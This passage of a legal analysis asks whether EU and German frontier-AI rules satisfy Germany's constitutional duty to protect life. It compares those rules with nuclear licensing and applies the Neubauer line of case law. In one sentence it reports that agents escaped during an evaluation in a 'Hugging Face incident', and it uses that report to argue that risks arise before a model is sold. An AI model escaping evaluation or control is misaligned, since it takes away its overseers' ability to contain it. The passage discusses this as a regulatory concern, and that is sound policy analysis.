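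The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including Article 9, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of frontier models started on time. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model is one example.

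Germany's implementing law followed a day later, a year after the EU's deadline. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the main supervisor of AI systems and the central office for complaints. It also creates an independent three-member chamber that supervises certain sensitive systems, such as those used by the police and the courts, and must report to the Bundestag every year. The law deals with authorities, support for innovation and fines, and contains no separate safety duties for frontier models.

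The German government deliberately created no new duties for companies in its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026). It explained that companies' duties already follow from the AI Act, which it treated mainly as product regulation. The government estimated that the agency needed 33.2 posts for its specialist work and that the federal cybersecurity agency needed 13. Almost all of this work concerns AI systems, so the German authorities will not become a second supervisor of frontier models.

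### Compared with a nuclear licence

In Kalkar, the Court accepted residual risk under a statute that protected a plant's neighbours by requiring the operator to get a licence from a public authority. The AI rules give public authorities a smaller role.

| | Nuclear power station | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable level? | Parliament sets the standard, and an authority applies it to each plant | The developer sets and applies its own criteria, and the Commission can object |
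| Does approval come before operation? | Yes, the operator needs a licence | No, the developer notifies the Commission and reports on the risks |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The applicant must show that the required precautions are in place | The developer must assess the risk, but the Commission must justify intervening |
| How does the standard follow new knowledge? | The authority applies the current state of science and technology | Developers use state-of-the-art methods and review their safety frameworks at least once a year |

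The AI rules come closest to nuclear law in how they deal with new knowledge. The AI Act uses open terms such as "state of the art" for much the same reason as the Atomic Energy Act, since a detailed test from 2024 would already be out of date. But the state of the art depends on what developers and testers can currently do. If nobody knows how to test reliably for a dangerous tendency, a developer may use the best available test and still learn little about whether its model has that tendency.

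The lack of prior approval also means that developers benefit from doubt about a model's safety. A reactor cannot run until the authority approves it, but a model can be on sale to millions of people while the AI Office is still reading the developer's report. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which could prevent some harm, but the developer does not have to wait for a favourable result.

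The only activity that requires approval under German AI law is testing certain high-risk systems under real conditions, for which a company needs permission from the supervisory authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the permission as granted, whereas a reactor operator could not have obtained a licence just because the authority failed to answer.

A person living near a nuclear installation could ask a court to annul its licence, as the neighbour at Brunsbüttel successfully did. A frontier model has no licence for a court to annul, though anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the Act. This is a weaker instrument because the office decides what to do about the complaint.

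These differences alone do not establish a breach, since parliament may choose a method other than licensing. But the comparison shows where the AI rules leave more to the developer, and a complainant would concentrate on those points.

### The test for a breach

A complainant could not say that protective measures are missing altogether. Most of these measures come from the EU, but that should not matter, because they bind a developer who sells in Germany just as a German statute would. A court would examine Germany's implementing law, which would look thin on its own, together with the other rules. As in the case about undisclosed software flaws, a complainant would have to discuss all the provisions that might help, here the AI Act, the Code and the law on cybersecurity and dangerous pathogens.

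The next question is whether the measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate. Neubauer gives two examples of such failure that can help answer it: emission cuts that never lead to climate neutrality, and adaptation without any emission cuts.

An AI policy limited to repairing damage would resemble adaptation alone. Parliament might make developers liable for all harm, oblige them to buy insurance and stockpile vaccines, but let them release any model they liked. Liability would give them some reason to be careful, but the state would not restrict the source of the danger.

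The counterpart of emission cuts without neutrality would be a policy that improves safety every year but lets the total danger grow. Suppose a law required developers to halve the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards each year, while better models made each successful request four times as harmful. The expected harm would change by a factor of

½ × 4 = 2,

so it would double every year although every developer obeyed the law. A policy of that kind has no point at which the danger must stop growing.

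The existing rules avoid both failures. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks before anyone is harmed, and the Code obliges signatories to stop when a risk exceeds their limit. But a signatory can revise its own framework, and if developers regularly raised their limits as their models became more capable, the rules would begin to resemble the policy in the calculation. The AI Office could object to such revisions, so a court would have to check whether it had.

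### Do the rules fall significantly short?

The remaining question is whether protection falls significantly short of its goal, which a court can answer only if it can identify that goal. In Neubauer, the court could take the goal from the Climate Change Act, which specified a temperature limit. The AI Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which is too general to serve as a measure. A court would therefore have to derive the goal from the right to life itself.

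The government could make a good case that the rules are enough. They cover the risks that experts fear most, and they apply to American and Chinese companies that Germany would struggle to regulate alone. Developers know their own models better than any authority does, so it makes sense for them to do the first assessment, as reactor builders did. The Commission can check the result, demand changes and remove the model. It has had these powers for only four months, so a court could hardly conclude that they have failed. In Neubauer, the Constitutional Court also tolerated weak measures as long as the state still had time to correct them.

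The government could add that many critics want fewer rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only bought time. Her criticism is more about high-risk systems than frontier models, but it supports the point that legislators must balance conflicting interests, which is the Court's main reason for restraint.

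A complainant would begin with the developers' conflict of interest. A company that sets a strict limit may have to withhold a model while a competitor with a looser limit sells a similar one. German courts defer to an authority's assessment of risk because the executive is responsible to parliament and the public. That reason does not apply to a company's assessment of its own product. The AI Office would therefore have to provide the independent review, and with 36 evaluators it may depend heavily on what the companies tell it.

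The complainant could also argue that the power to order a model's withdrawal comes too late once a developer has published it for anyone to download, because the order cannot remove the copies people already have.

Another gap concerns models that developers never sell. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped during an evaluation, so the danger can arise before there is a product to regulate. Article 55 covers risks from the development of a model that falls under it, but a company might use its most capable model only internally. It is uncertain how far the Act covers such a model, and a complainant could fairly argue that people's protection should not depend on a generous interpretation.

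The objections about self-set limits and internal models are serious, because more staff or experience would not remove them. But they probably would not establish a breach under the Court's usual test. The complainant would have to show a clear failure, and the state could point to binding duties, an active supervisor and the power to stop a model. In Neubauer, the Court found no breach of the duty to protect, although it thought the 2030 target might be too weak.

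The complainant would have a better chance under the collider order. If the goal is to practically exclude a catastrophe, a court would have to ask who has established that the rules achieve it. A developer's statement that a risk is acceptable under its own criteria does not establish this, and the AI Office does not have to confirm the statement before release. Listing the existing rules would therefore no longer be enough for the government to win. It would have to produce an independent assessment or argue that the chamber's standard does not apply to private developers. The latter argument might succeed, since a chamber order has limited authority.

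### What Germany may still do

EU law would narrow any remedy. The AI Act is meant to keep national rules from dividing the common market, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends it, rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for harmonising that market. A German licensing requirement for frontier models would therefore probably conflict with EU law, which takes precedence. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a paper by parliament's research service, says that the Act does not regulate AI exhaustively, but its examples are mostly other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection. Where EU law fully determines the rules, the Constitutional Court has since 2019 reviewed their application under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of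 the Basic Law, so a complainant might have to rely on the Charter's right to life. Germany still has considerable room to act outside the regulation of models. It can control access to dangerous pathogens, protect hospitals and power grids, act on national security, and pay for its own experts to test models. It can press the EU for stricter rules and more staff for the AI Office. It can also negotiate internationally, as Neubauer requires for a danger that no state can control alone. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that, despite American resistance to international regulation, the EU backs a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the plan, and 20 other countries have signed it.
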